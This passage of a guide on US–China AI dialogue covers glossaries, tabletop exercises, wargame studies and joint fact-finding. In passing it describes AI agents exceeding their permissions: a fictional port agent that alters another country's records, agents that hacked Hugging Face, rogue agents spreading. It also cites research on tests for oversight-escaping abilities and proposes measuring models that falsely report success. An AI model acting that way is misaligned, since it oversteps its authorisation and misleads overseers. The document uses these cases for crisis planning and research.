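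Each delegation should then apply the other's definition. If the Americans use the Chinese text and pick the same eight cases the Chinese delegation picked, they have understood it. If they pick only five, either the text is unclear or they have misread it. This is a better check than asking whether everyone understands, because people tend to say yes. With six terms and ten cases per term, each participant makes sixty decisions per round, so at a minute per decision, the two rounds take about two hours.

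The technical adviser can bring the terms marked "overlapping" or "different" to the first mixed groups, and the interpreters should have the whole list by then. Spending much of the meeting on definitions would be a mistake. A glossary is one of the easier projects for adversaries to agree on, and they can work on it for years while putting off harder subjects. The Diplomat notes that some people saw the five powers' glossary as a distraction, although Li Bin and Rose Gottemoeller, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, considered it necessary.

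### How glossaries go wrong

Copying definitions from official documents is safe for glossary writers and shows readers what a government means by a term, but the documents can contradict one another. The Brookings glossary follows one American source in excluding missiles from "unmanned systems" and another in defining a guided missile as "an unmanned vehicle". A footnote mentions the conflict but doesn't resolve it. Some of the sources are also old. The entry for "intelligent weapons" consists of a 2008 definition of intelligence in unmanned systems, which would tell a Chinese engineer very little about Americans' current worries. The delegations in the invented meeting could quote the official text and add a sentence on how people in their own laboratories use the word.

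Similar wording can also hide a disagreement. The Chinese definition of an unmanned system is almost identical to the American one, and both use the phrase "electro-mechanical system", but only the American definition excludes missiles. If the two countries agreed to limit unmanned systems, they might discover only afterwards that one of them had meant to include cruise missiles.

Both glossaries also define "meaningful human control". The American definition requires informed decisions by operators, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. The Chinese authors note that the term isn't official and take it to mean that people confirm the weapon's actions at critical moments, including just before a strike. Suppose a well-trained officer approves an attack at noon and the weapon strikes at three without further confirmation. That might meet the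 American definition, but it would not meet the Chinese one. The Chinese standard is stricter here, which a reader would not expect from the five features of an unacceptable weapon.

Finally, an entry can become outdated as technology changes. Neither of the 2024 glossaries defines an AI agent. The American definition of "intelligent cluster/swarm systems" covers robots and uninhabited vehicles that coordinate their actions. The Chinese definition covers AI servers under unified control, and groups of simple individuals that cooperate to solve a complex task. Neither definition quite fits the 700 software agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Brookings calls its glossary a living document, but the updates it lists have all added new terms. The 2008 committees planned to revise old entries too, and to let readers of the online version see what had changed. An annual review may already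 be too slow for AI, so either delegation should be able to reopen an entry as soon as an incident doesn't fit the definition.

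## Designing and running tabletop exercises

An invented incident can also expose a bad definition. In a tabletop exercise, participants respond to a fictional scenario that unfolds in steps, often while playing assigned roles. The organisers advance the scenario with injects, which are new pieces of information such as a news report or a message from a minister.

The case Professor Zhao and Dr Reed argued about, in which an AI agent gave itself access to a server, was a very small scenario. Zhao thought a company needn't tell anyone as long as it can switch the agent off. In a longer exercise, he might play the government of the country where the server is, and would have to decide within ten minutes whether this is an attack. His decision would show how far he trusts a foreign company to describe its own mistakes. If he then wants companies to report at once, he can say so as the minister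 of an invented country, without taking back what he said earlier.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at the Hoover Institution, has written scenarios for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), she recalled that the two teams departed from their prepared remarks when given even simple hypothetical cases. The first case they tried included the use of nuclear weapons, and they found that they could discuss it.

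### The dead pilot in the Thailand series

The best-known exercise of this kind comes from the separate series of talks that met in Thailand in 2024. A former senior US official described it to DefenseScoop. It involved two countries, which the organisers called Green-Land and Blue-Land. A weapon belonging to one country hit a plane from the other and killed the pilot. The weapon's algorithm had made an error, and the players had to prove to the other side that nobody had meant to kill the pilot.

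The official said that when relations are as tense as those between the United States and China, nobody would believe either country's claim that an apparent attack was an accident. A country that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing. According to the official, a government can only prove an accident if it has worked hard beforehand on safety standards and on openness about its technology.

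The official called this exercise an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had to go beyond principles. The group was also drafting standards for investigating accidents. Neither country is likely to let the other's government lead an investigation, so each needs another reason to believe that the other has found the cause and won't use the weapon again until it has fixed the fault.

All of this comes from one anonymous American official who was deeply involved in the talks. No Chinese participant seems to have described the exercise in public, and the official didn't say when it took place or what the Americans learned from it. DefenseScoop also reports that such scenarios were meant to show that broad principles would not help the two militaries in practice. If an exercise is designed to demonstrate a conclusion, the fact that players reach it is weak evidence that it is true, though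 the exercise may still be a good way to teach it.

An exercise that shows how hard it is to tell an accident from an attack also shows a would-be attacker that an accident makes a good excuse. This is a reason to spend the debrief on what would count as proof, rather than stopping once participants see that they lacked it.

### What role-play can predict

People can learn things by acting out a conflict that they would not learn by thinking about it. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) compared ways of predicting how eight real conflicts had ended, including pay disputes, a corporate takeover and a 1975 confrontation between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. Green disguised the names and gave participants a short list of possible decisions. Some students used only their judgement to choose the most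 likely one, while others played the parties and negotiated until they reached a decision, which counted as their forecast.

| Method | Correct, average of eight conflicts | Correct, Iraq and Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% | 33% |
| Students using their judgement | 31% | 51% |
| Game theorists | 31% | 75% |
| Students playing the parties | 62% | 90% |

Hardly anyone expected this result. When Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate each method would be, their median guesses were 50% for the game theorists and 40% for the role-players.

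Acting out a conflict in groups seems to predict the parties' decisions better than imagining their points of view. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked people to imagine themselves as the parties in nine conflicts and predict their decisions. Naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and second-year undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60% of the time, probably because role-players hear replies from someone with a different interest instead of having to invent them.

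That is encouraging for a workshop because the students had no special knowledge of the parties they played. But eight or nine conflicts are a small sample, and the right answer was always on the list. Nobody can write such a list for the first serious loss of control over an AI system. The studies also measured how well role-players predicted decisions, not whether adversaries understood each other better after playing together.

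### Experimental wargames

In an experimental wargame, researchers run the same crisis many times and change one feature of it to see whether players decide differently. The results can differ from those of a survey. *Evidence of the unthinkable* describes SIGNAL, an experimental wargame about nuclear weapons that are tailored to particular uses. It found that these weapons seemed to make escalation more likely in a survey, but the effect was smaller when people played the game.

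Schneider and two colleagues at the US Naval War College ran a game with 580 players about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. One worry was that a country unsure whether hackers had got into its nuclear systems would strike first, while it still could. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports that this fear created no immediate incentive for pre-emption in the games. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The amount of AI a rival used had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

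An organiser can't tell whether these results are reassuring or whether a game lasting a few hours doesn't frighten people enough. Anyone who wants to try the format can get the materials for Schneider's game from the Hoover Institution's Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes the wargame closest to the subject of the invented meeting, in which 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president. In the scenario, a US carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and the teams recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second round, the president has used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it has misfired and caused casualties on the Chinese boats. The researchers varied what they told the teams about the weapon's accuracy and the crew's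 training, but neither made a significant difference, while China's reaction to the misfire did. Teams that began aggressively had a 94% chance of acting aggressively in the second round, compared with 65% for teams that began by calming things down.

Lamparth and colleagues then had language models simulate the teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed with one another, a pattern the paper calls "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

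Those models are now outdated, and later tests have had mixed results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw. But when League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, the players avoided war. This surprised the researchers so much that they raised the stakes and tried again.

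A language model could help the third party rehearse an exercise and find flaws in the scenario. Letting one play a country whose delegation is absent would be unwise, because if the model escalated, nobody could tell whether it did so because of the country's interests, the wording of the instructions or the choice of model.

### AI exercises with one nationality or two

Exercises about advanced AI are now common. In Intelligence Rising, players act as countries such as the United States and China, and companies such as Alphabet and Baidu, that are trying to develop radically transformative AI. It grew out of a free-form game that had been run thirty times when *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) described it as a way to explore plausible futures and find the critical decisions in them. Rich Girven of the research organisation RAND counted 52 runs of RAND's nine scenarios in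 about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

One of RAND's scenarios is about loss of control of AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs, each with 11 to 14 players acting as the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading around the world.

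The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They recognised that they could hardly do both, and also looked for steps that would be right in either case, such as protecting power and water systems.

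This agrees with the lesson from Thailand and comes from a better-documented exercise. But the players were American officials, former officials and researchers, and nobody played the Chinese government. The players therefore had to decide for themselves whether China would cooperate, which is much like the solitary guessing that failed in Green and Armstrong's study.

The American and Chinese players in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue moved from written hypotheticals to games, and they played on the same side when they met in person. They studied how a mistake by an AI-enabled system might escalate during a conventional war. Lu Chuanying, one of the Chinese players, told a Brookings audience that the discussion had impressed him most, and that nobody wanted things to get out of control. This is encouraging, although few people would show a willingness to escalate in front of the other delegation.

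These accounts date from January 2025 and describe earlier games. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dialogue had reached its fourteenth round by June 2026. Later rounds may have included exercises, but no public account seems to describe one held in 2025 or 2026 with both Chinese and American players. In May 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua was still proposing "joint or parallel scenario exercises", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In a parallel exercise each country would presumably play the same scenario at home and compare results. That avoids the need for visas, but again nobody from the other side is there to respond to the players' moves.

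### Choosing the countries, teams and rules

Invented countries are the better choice for most Track II exercises. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Everyone will still think of the United States and China, but a Chinese scientist can criticise an invented government without criticising her own. However, players fill gaps in the scenario with different assumptions from their own countries, such as whether a regulator can order a company to shut down a system. A page of facts about each invented country, with the same powers for both governments, prevents most of these misunderstandings.

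The organisers also have to decide whether to group players by country or mix them. National teams show how a delegation reaches a decision and who defers to whom, so they would suit a rehearsal of an official incident channel. But they also turn the exercise into a contest between the two countries. Mixed teams make it harder for players to treat the other delegation as the opponent, though they may agree too easily.

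Participants who play the other side's country learn which of its choices they can't explain, but they may also exaggerate the part, as Kaufman found when people argued for their opponents. Having one member of each delegation play the country together avoids most of this exaggeration. If the American says that the minister would obviously retaliate, the Chinese partner can ask why.

Who writes the scenario affects what participants learn before the exercise starts. In the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, the two sides took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider said the differences between them revealed which dangers each side took most seriously. For the invented meeting, each delegation could send the third party half a page on the incident it worries about most. The third party would show both descriptions to everyone and write a scenario that draws on both. One scientist from each country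 would check the background facts but wouldn't see the injects.

AI scientists will want more technical detail than the exercise needs. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study paid little attention to the weapon's accuracy, but engineers could spend half an hour on how an agent got a password. The facilitator can say, "Assume it happened, and write down your objection for the debrief." Leaving out such details also keeps the scenario from becoming advice on how a system might evade oversight.

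An umpire can use judgment or fixed rules to decide what follows from the players' choices. In a US–China meeting, an umpire who rules that one country would retaliate has taken a position on the question the delegations disagree about. Lamparth and colleagues avoided this by making the second round independent of what a team had done in the first. The weapon misfired for every team, and the researchers chose at random whether China then tried to escalate or to keep the status quo. This also makes it possible to compare groups. But players lose interest if nothing they do matters, so they should be able to respond to one another within each round.

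### A half-day exercise for the invented meeting

The premise is a malfunction that looks like an attack, which Xiao Qian fears could happen. Xiao points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that governments may have little time to find out which it is.

The exercise fills the second morning of the timetable. The twenty-four scientists work in their four mixed groups of six, and each group splits into three pairs of one American and one Chinese scientist. One pair runs a company in the invented country of Arvia, where the company's AI agent manages cargo at the ports. Another pair plays Arvia's government, and the last plays the government of Borea, a rival across the sea. A scientist who is less comfortable in English should sit next to the group's interpreter.

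Each pair also gets a card with a fact it may keep to itself. A week ago, one of the company's engineers reported that the agent was behaving oddly, and a manager did nothing. Arvia's government knows that the company's records would show where it ships military supplies. Borea's port ignored a warning about its computer security. Everyone therefore has some reason to withhold information, even though nobody in the story has planned an attack.

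| Time | What the players learn | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:15 | Rules, roles, country facts and private cards | Nothing yet |
| 9:15–9:40 | **Inject 1.** The company finds that its agent has changed records at a port in Borea, where it has no permission to work. Switching it off would close Arvia's own ports for a day. Arvia's government knows only that a journalist is asking about the agent. Borea knows only that containers are going missing. | Company: whether to switch the agent off, and whom to tell. Arvia: whether to question the company or warn Borea. Borea: whom to ask for an explanation. |
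| 9:40–10:05 | **Inject 2.** Everyone learns that the Borean port has stopped working and that a hospital is short of a medicine stuck there. Borean newspapers call it an attack. The company can't confirm that the agent is no longer active. | Company: what to tell each government. Arvia: whether to accept responsibility, and what help to offer. Borea: whether to call it an attack in public. |
| 10:05–10:30 | **Inject 3.** A patient has died. Borea's armed forces want permission to disable Arvian data centres and need an answer within an hour. The company's records could help to show whether a person gave the order, but they contain trade secrets. | Company and Arvia: which records to show, and to whom. Borea: what proof it would accept, and whether to approve the attack. |
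| 10:30–11:00 | Break | Players leave their roles |
| 11:00–11:45 | Debrief | What the group has learned |
| 11:45–12:30 | Drafting | One idea to recommend, and the main objection to it |

For each inject, the pairs have five minutes to read and ask questions, then ten to agree on a decision and write it down. They then have ten minutes to tell the other pairs as much as they wish and to respond. Each pair writes down its decision before this discussion because otherwise the most senior person at the table decides for all three pairs.

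For the first inject, each pair gets its own card. The later injects still make sense if the company has switched the agent off, since it can't be sure the shutdown worked. They also make sense if Arvia has already confessed everything, since Borea still has to decide whether to believe it. The facilitator never reveals whether somebody gave the agent a secret order. The players wouldn't know that in a real crisis, and revealing it at the end would make them argue about who had guessed right.

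Before the debrief, everyone returns to their own name and chair. The note-taker records what a role did, never what the person playing it said. The facilitator can then ask:

- When did Borea first suspect an attack, and what would have changed its mind?
- What did you want to know that another pair already knew?
- What did you hold back, and under what arrangement could you have shared it?
- Which steps would have been right whether this was an accident or an attack?
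- What would someone have had to set up a month earlier?
- Which part of the story was unrealistic, and would a more realistic version have changed your decision?

The fifth question leads into the drafting. One group might recommend that each country name an office that companies and foreign officials can call at any hour, similar to the emergency contact points Xiao suggests. Another might list the records a company should keep so that an outsider could later check whether a person had given an order. Over lunch, the facilitators put the four groups' decisions on one page, arranged by role, for each delegation to review in its caucus.

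If the morning starts late, merging the first two injects is better than shortening the debrief, because players who break for lunch without discussing a threatened cyberattack will mostly remember who threatened whom.

### How exercises go wrong

Some participants play to win. A pair playing Borea might delay its answers to make Arvia nervous, because they enjoy outwitting the other side. It helps to keep no score and to tell everyone at the start that the purpose is to find the moment when a better arrangement would have prevented the crisis. If a pair still plays to win, the facilitator can ask what their government is afraid of at that moment. But competitive play can be realistic, since real ministers also want to look strong. An exercise in which everyone behaves like a reasonable scientist will make incidents look easier to manage than they are.

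Caricature is a related problem. If someone plays the company's director as a crook or Borea's minister as a hothead, the others learn only what that player thinks of companies or ministers. The facilitator can ask for a reason for the choice that the minister's own advisers would accept. If the pair can't find one, they should choose again. This is also a good time to consult scientists in the group from a country with a similar institution.

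A more serious danger is that players reveal real plans. Someone who has advised a government on cyberattacks may respond to an inject with what her government would actually do, because that is the answer she knows. Using invented countries reduces this risk but does not remove it. The rules should forbid players from describing real procedures and allow them to skip any decision without giving a reason. The facilitator should also not ask, "Is that what Washington would do?", because the question invites one delegation to collect information on the other. The answer may also mislead, since a government that wants to appear calm can send players who will act calmly.

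Finally, people treat one run as a forecast. If all four groups in the invented meeting approved the Borean attack, someone would report that such a crisis leads to war. Even if the groups were independent, that result would be compatible with a true approval rate as low as about 47%, using the usual 5% threshold. The groups aren't independent, since the players share a profession and have spent a day talking to one another.

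Green's results also suggest that a single role-play is an unreliable forecast. Single role-plays were right 62% of the time on average, while combining ten or more role-plays of each conflict gave correct forecasts for seven of the eight conflicts. Anyone telling officials about the exercise should therefore report what the groups found missing, such as a telephone number or a trustworthy record, and should not say that scientists have predicted a war.

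## Running joint fact-finding on contested technical questions

In joint fact-finding, the two sides agree on a factual question, a method and the experts, and then examine the evidence together. Delegations that disagree about how often a real AI system misbehaves need evidence that neither side can dismiss as the other's propaganda. A tabletop exercise can show that two governments lack a record both would trust, but it can't provide this evidence.

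Joint fact-finding comes from American disputes over rivers, water and pollution. *A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe* (Karl, Susskind and Wallace, 2007) describes how, without it, each side tends to exploit uncertainty, and scientists with opposite interpretations cancel each other out. The paper's oldest example is from 1739, when tanneries were dumping waste into a creek in Philadelphia. Benjamin Franklin described the health risks and wanted the tanneries to move. The industry's experts replied that moving would disrupt trade and that the tanneries could regulate themselves.

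Karl and colleagues set three minimum conditions for joint fact-finding. First, all the main groups must help frame the inquiry, and must choose who represents them and who does the research. Second, a neutral professional must run the discussions, and the scientists must stay to discuss what their findings mean after handing in their report. Finally, whoever convened the process must promise to accept a written statement from the group and to answer for any decision not to follow it.

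The promise is the hardest condition for the hypothetical meeting to satisfy. In the American cases, the convener is normally the government agency that will make the decision, whereas no ministry in Washington or Beijing has to read the twenty-four scientists' findings. The organisers could ask for less, for example that one official in each capital agree beforehand to receive the findings and reply to them.

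### The procedure step by step

Karl and colleagues divide the work into six stages, from preparing the process to communicating its results. Two delegations that want to test an AI model could adapt them as follows:

1. **Frame an answerable question.** "Is this model safe?" mixes facts with judgements about acceptable risk. "How often does this model tell its user that a failed task has succeeded?" is something people can count.
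2. **Agree on the method and the experts.** Each side nominates experts, who disclose who pays them, and each side may reject the other's nominees.
3. **Say beforehand what each result would mean.** Each delegation writes down which results would change its recommendations, and how.
4. **Gather the data.** Both sides run the test and keep complete records.
5. **Interpret the results together.** The people who ran the test explain it to both delegations before anyone drafts a conclusion.
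6. **Record dissent.** Anyone who disagrees explains why in writing, and the report includes the explanation.

The third step comes before the results because once the delegations have a number, everyone can think of a reason why it supports what they already believed. People in a hurry will probably skip this step, since it feels odd to discuss results that don't exist yet.

The scientists could finish the first three steps in two and a half days and run the test in the following weeks. In 1998, an expert panel on farm water use in California did all its deliberating in two and a half days, and its report shaped a programme that a wide range of groups accepted. But the facilitators had already agreed with the main parties on how to recruit the panel and when it would report, and had held a one-day session to formulate its questions.

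### A cancer study in Maine

Joint fact-finding can fail to answer the disputed question. In the early 1990s, some residents of four small towns in Maine blamed a paper mill for what they believed was an unusual number of cancers. The mill employed about 35% of the region's workers, so others feared that the accusation would ruin the local economy. State and federal agencies and residents formed a coalition in 1994, and a federal grant funded the process because nobody would have trusted it if the mill had paid.

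The group rejected some experts over incomplete disclosures before it agreed on an epidemiologist. Its members then found that some of them wanted to know whether the towns had more cancer than the rest of the state, while others wanted to know what had caused it. They agreed to study the number of cases, with help from a member who had experience in epidemiology and represented groups that wanted to study causes. Because this member came from their side, the others who wanted to study causes could accept the narrower question more easily.

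The members couldn't agree on what the results meant, and neither could the outside reviewers they asked. The technical subcommittee eventually issued a report that nine of its ten members supported, and the tenth wrote a letter explaining his concerns. The process never established whether the towns had a cancer cluster or whether the mill was responsible.

Karl and colleagues count this as a success because the residents learned about scientific uncertainty and started programmes for cancer screening, radon detection and giving up smoking. That seems generous for a fact-finding exercise, although the programmes were sensible whatever had caused the cancers. Karl and colleagues also chose their three cases as examples of success, so the cases can't show how often the method works. The MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Joint Fact-Finding* warns that people who use the same results may still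 disagree because they hold different values and interpret data differently.

### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan and Nevada

The closest precedent for US–China work on AI is a private project on nuclear testing. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials later accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit. They also argued that nobody could reliably verify a complete ban.

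On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to build three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. The first year would cost the Americans an estimated $2.4 million, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* records that a team from three American universities set up the first station in Kazakhstan on July 9, six weeks after the signing.

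Soviet and American scientists ran the Kazakh stations together, 200 to 300 kilometres from the test site. Cochran (1989), in *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban...*, reports that they set off three large chemical explosions in September 1987. They knew the size, place and time of each explosion, so they could check the instruments' readings against those facts.

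Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) describe a false alarm in *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*, a Russian history of the Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests. Two minutes before a planned explosion, the seismograph began to move, and many people in the room thought someone had fired early. A seismologist from San Diego quickly recognised the signal as a distant earthquake. The explosion took place on schedule, and its waves arrived about 25 seconds later.

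The stations could detect explosions of about ten tonnes, less than a ten-thousandth of the treaty limit, and locate them to within three to five kilometres. The project also helped explain the accusations against the Soviet Union. Rock in Kazakhstan weakens seismic waves less than rock in Nevada does, so an explosion in Kazakhstan produces waves more than twice as large as those from an equal explosion in Nevada. If wave size rose in proportion to the size of the explosion, an analyst using the Nevada scale would mistake a 100-kiloton Soviet test for one of more than 200 kilotons.

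Thomas Cochran, who had conceived the project, told a Senate committee in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (Cochran, 1990) that the accusations rested on this kind of error. He could also cite the US Congress's technology office, which had concluded in 1988 that Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. The estimates were rough in any case. In 1974, a test measured at 150 kilotons had, with 95% confidence, a true yield between 75 and 300 kilotons.

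A joint study of AI should avoid one weakness of this project. NRDC called itself an honest broker, but its stated purpose was to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, which would have made the opposite finding awkward to report. The shared instruments and known explosions offered some protection because they gave sceptics something to check.

Participants told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists in both countries already knew most of the scientific findings, including the difference between the rocks. The project's main achievement was to demonstrate these findings in public, which made them harder for politicians to deny. It may therefore be worth jointly establishing facts that every AI researcher at the talks already accepts, if officials in either country dispute them.

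The project's effect on policy is less certain. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC credited its project with this vote, but the provision did not survive negotiations with the Senate. From 1988 the US government paid for the American work at the Soviet stations, and in 1990 the two countries agreed to use seismic stations on each other's territory to check the 1974 treaty. Amramina and Pilipenko say that the project got the talks between the two countries moving again, but both belong to the Moscow institute that ran the Soviet half of the project. Mikhail Gorbachev's interest in ending nuclear tests must also have helped.

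### The Group of Scientific Experts

A second group of seismologists had a mandate from governments and worked much more slowly. Scientists had been meeting in Geneva to discuss detecting nuclear tests since a conference of experts in 1958. Console (2025) recalls in *The GSE Story* that after another meeting in 1973, two young Swedish researchers concluded that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a permanent Group of Scientific Experts. It had held thirty-two sessions by August 1991, according to its progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Its members came from both Cold War blocs, and a Chinese expert appears in a group photograph from 1986.

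The group's task was to design a system for detecting and identifying seismic events, not to decide whether governments should ban nuclear tests. The group divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of every signal, including its arrival time and strength. Level II was the full recording, which stations sent only on request.

The experts tried out their designs in three worldwide tests:

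| Test | What the stations sent | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Summaries | A worldwide trial of routine reporting |
| 1991 | Summaries and full recordings | Fast transmission of much larger amounts of data |
| 1995–2000 | A continuous stream of data | A working prototype of a single international data centre |

The data came mainly from natural earthquakes, so sharing it revealed no military secrets. In the first two tests, up to four centres analysed the data (in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area), so no government had to rely on a rival's analysis. More than fifty countries took part in the third test, and its bulletins listed 99,212 events.

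Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that these tests formed the basis for the monitoring system in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Ringdal was the group's secretary throughout, and Console was one of its members, so neither account is independent. But the treaty does provide for a worldwide seismic network much like the one the group had tested. Its member states, not its technical secretariat, judge whether someone has broken it, which suggests that rival governments found it easier to share measurements than to agree on a verdict.

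AI scientists could copy much of this. They could exchange short summaries of every test run, with full transcripts available on request. They could practise on models and tasks with no strategic value, as the seismologists practised on earthquakes, and have teams in both countries analyse the same files. They couldn't copy the timetable, because twenty years passed between the group's first session and the treaty, which still hadn't entered into force in 2024.

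### What rivals can study without giving too much away

American and Chinese scientists already do a lot of AI research together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers since 2017. To judge which safety research would be risky for rival countries to share, they look for four dangers. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or let the rival do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

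The table gives one illustrative question for each area they examine. The risks and safer versions mostly follow their analysis.

| Area | A question for both sides | What could go wrong | A safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | How can outsiders check how much computing power a training run used? | Inspectors learn how a data centre protects itself | Develop the method in the open and pay people who find flaws |
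| Protocols | Which events should count as AI incidents? | One country promotes rules that favour its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure | Can both countries use the same testing software? | Someone misuses shared computers or tampers with the software | Share general testing software, not computers |
| Evaluations | How reliable are the results of a test? | A technique for bringing out a model's full abilities also improves the rival's models | Test for false or biased answers, not skill at cyberattacks |

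Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against sharing any of the four. This ranking is a matter of judgement, and all twenty-two authors work at Western institutions. A Chinese team might well rank the areas differently. For example, it could find sharing test software easier than discussing visits to its data centres.

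Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, look at how scientists might reveal, just by talking, how to build a more powerful system or how powerful their country's systems already are. A scientist who describes a safety method can unintentionally help others build a more powerful system. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for instance, makes it easier to control but also more useful. A scientist can also reveal how powerful her country's systems are by mentioning which research her company is paying for.

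Guest and Williams suggest safety topics that should add little to a model's abilities, such as detecting unusual behaviour, discouraging AI systems from seeking too much influence, and keeping them safe when they interact with one another. They also include technical details of tests for abilities that could help an AI system escape oversight. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that a numerical test for a dangerous ability can guide someone who wants to build a system with that ability. Both have a point, because the scientists who need to detect such an ability may work for a company that could also train a model to have it.

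The delegations could reduce the problem by sharing how they score a test but not the techniques that make a model perform at its best. They would then know less about the model's upper limit, and should state this in their report. For a first joint study, it seems wiser to measure a behavior no developer wants, such as falsely reporting success, in a model anyone can download.

A shared review of published research is easier still. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, was a joint effort by thirty countries, including the United States and China, the European Union and the United Nations. Such a review needs no access to anyone's models, though Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments may try to influence it to serve their own interests. It can't settle a dispute that nobody has studied, but the gaps and conflicts it identifies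 in the evidence are a good source of questions for a joint test, and neither delegation has to propose them.

### When two laboratories get different results

Suppose the delegations choose an openly available model and want to know how often it tells its user that a failed task has succeeded. An American and a Chinese laboratory each run the agreed test 200 times. The American laboratory finds this behaviour in 24 trials, or 12%, and the Chinese laboratory in 38, or 19%. All figures in this example are invented.

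The gap is 7 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a slightly different gap each time the laboratories repeated the test. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary:

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200 + 0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points.

The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 14 points (1.96 standard errors on either side). The results are therefore consistent both with the model behaving identically in the two laboratories and with a gap twice as large as the one observed.

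Before rounding, the interval begins just below zero. If the Chinese laboratory had seen the behaviour in one more trial, the interval would have run from 0.4 to 14.6 and excluded zero. A delegation that wanted to announce a difference could then have called it statistically significant.

The teams can avoid arguing over whether the laboratories' results differ by agreeing beforehand what would count as a real difference. They might decide that a gap of less than 5 points wouldn't change anyone's recommendation. They would then call the results different if the whole interval for the gap lay above 5 points or below −5, and practically the same if the whole interval lay between −5 and 5. Any other interval, such as 0 to 14, would leave the question undecided.

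Under this rule, 200 trials were also too few. At these rates the interval is about 14 points wide, so it could not have fitted between −5 and 5, as it must for the teams to call their results practically the same. If the percentages stayed at 12% and 19%, 800 trials in each laboratory would narrow the interval to between 3.5 and 10.5 points, which is still undecided. With 3,200 trials each, it would run from 5.2 to 8.8, and the teams could call the results different. They should choose the number of trials before they start, because adding trials until they like the answer makes them more likely to be misled by chance.

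The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If each laboratory wrote its own ten prompts and ran each one twenty times, the answers to any one prompt would probably resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same prompt, 200 trials would provide only about as much information as 69 independent ones. The interval would widen to roughly −5 to 19 points.

Even a gap that isn't due to chance may tell the teams little about the model, because the laboratories may have run slightly different tests:

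- **Prompts.** The Chinese team translated the instructions, and its version puts more pressure on the model to finish.
- **Model versions.** One laboratory used a compressed copy of the model, or a setting that makes its answers more random.
- **Scoring.** The American scorers counted only direct lies. The Chinese scorers also counted vague answers that left the user believing the task had worked.

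Scoring is the easiest to check, since the teams can exchange transcripts and score each other's without running the model again. They might get these results:

| | American scoring | Chinese scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from the American laboratory | 12% | 16% |
| Transcripts from the Chinese laboratory | 15% | 19% |

The Chinese scoring adds 4 points for both sets of transcripts, so scoring accounts for 4 of the original 7 points, and prompts, model versions and chance account for the other 3. If the Chinese scorers counted everything the Americans counted and a few cases more, the two sides' scoring differs on only eight transcripts from each laboratory. The scientists can read all sixteen together in an afternoon and decide what they mean by a false report of success. A parallel glossary would have helped here.

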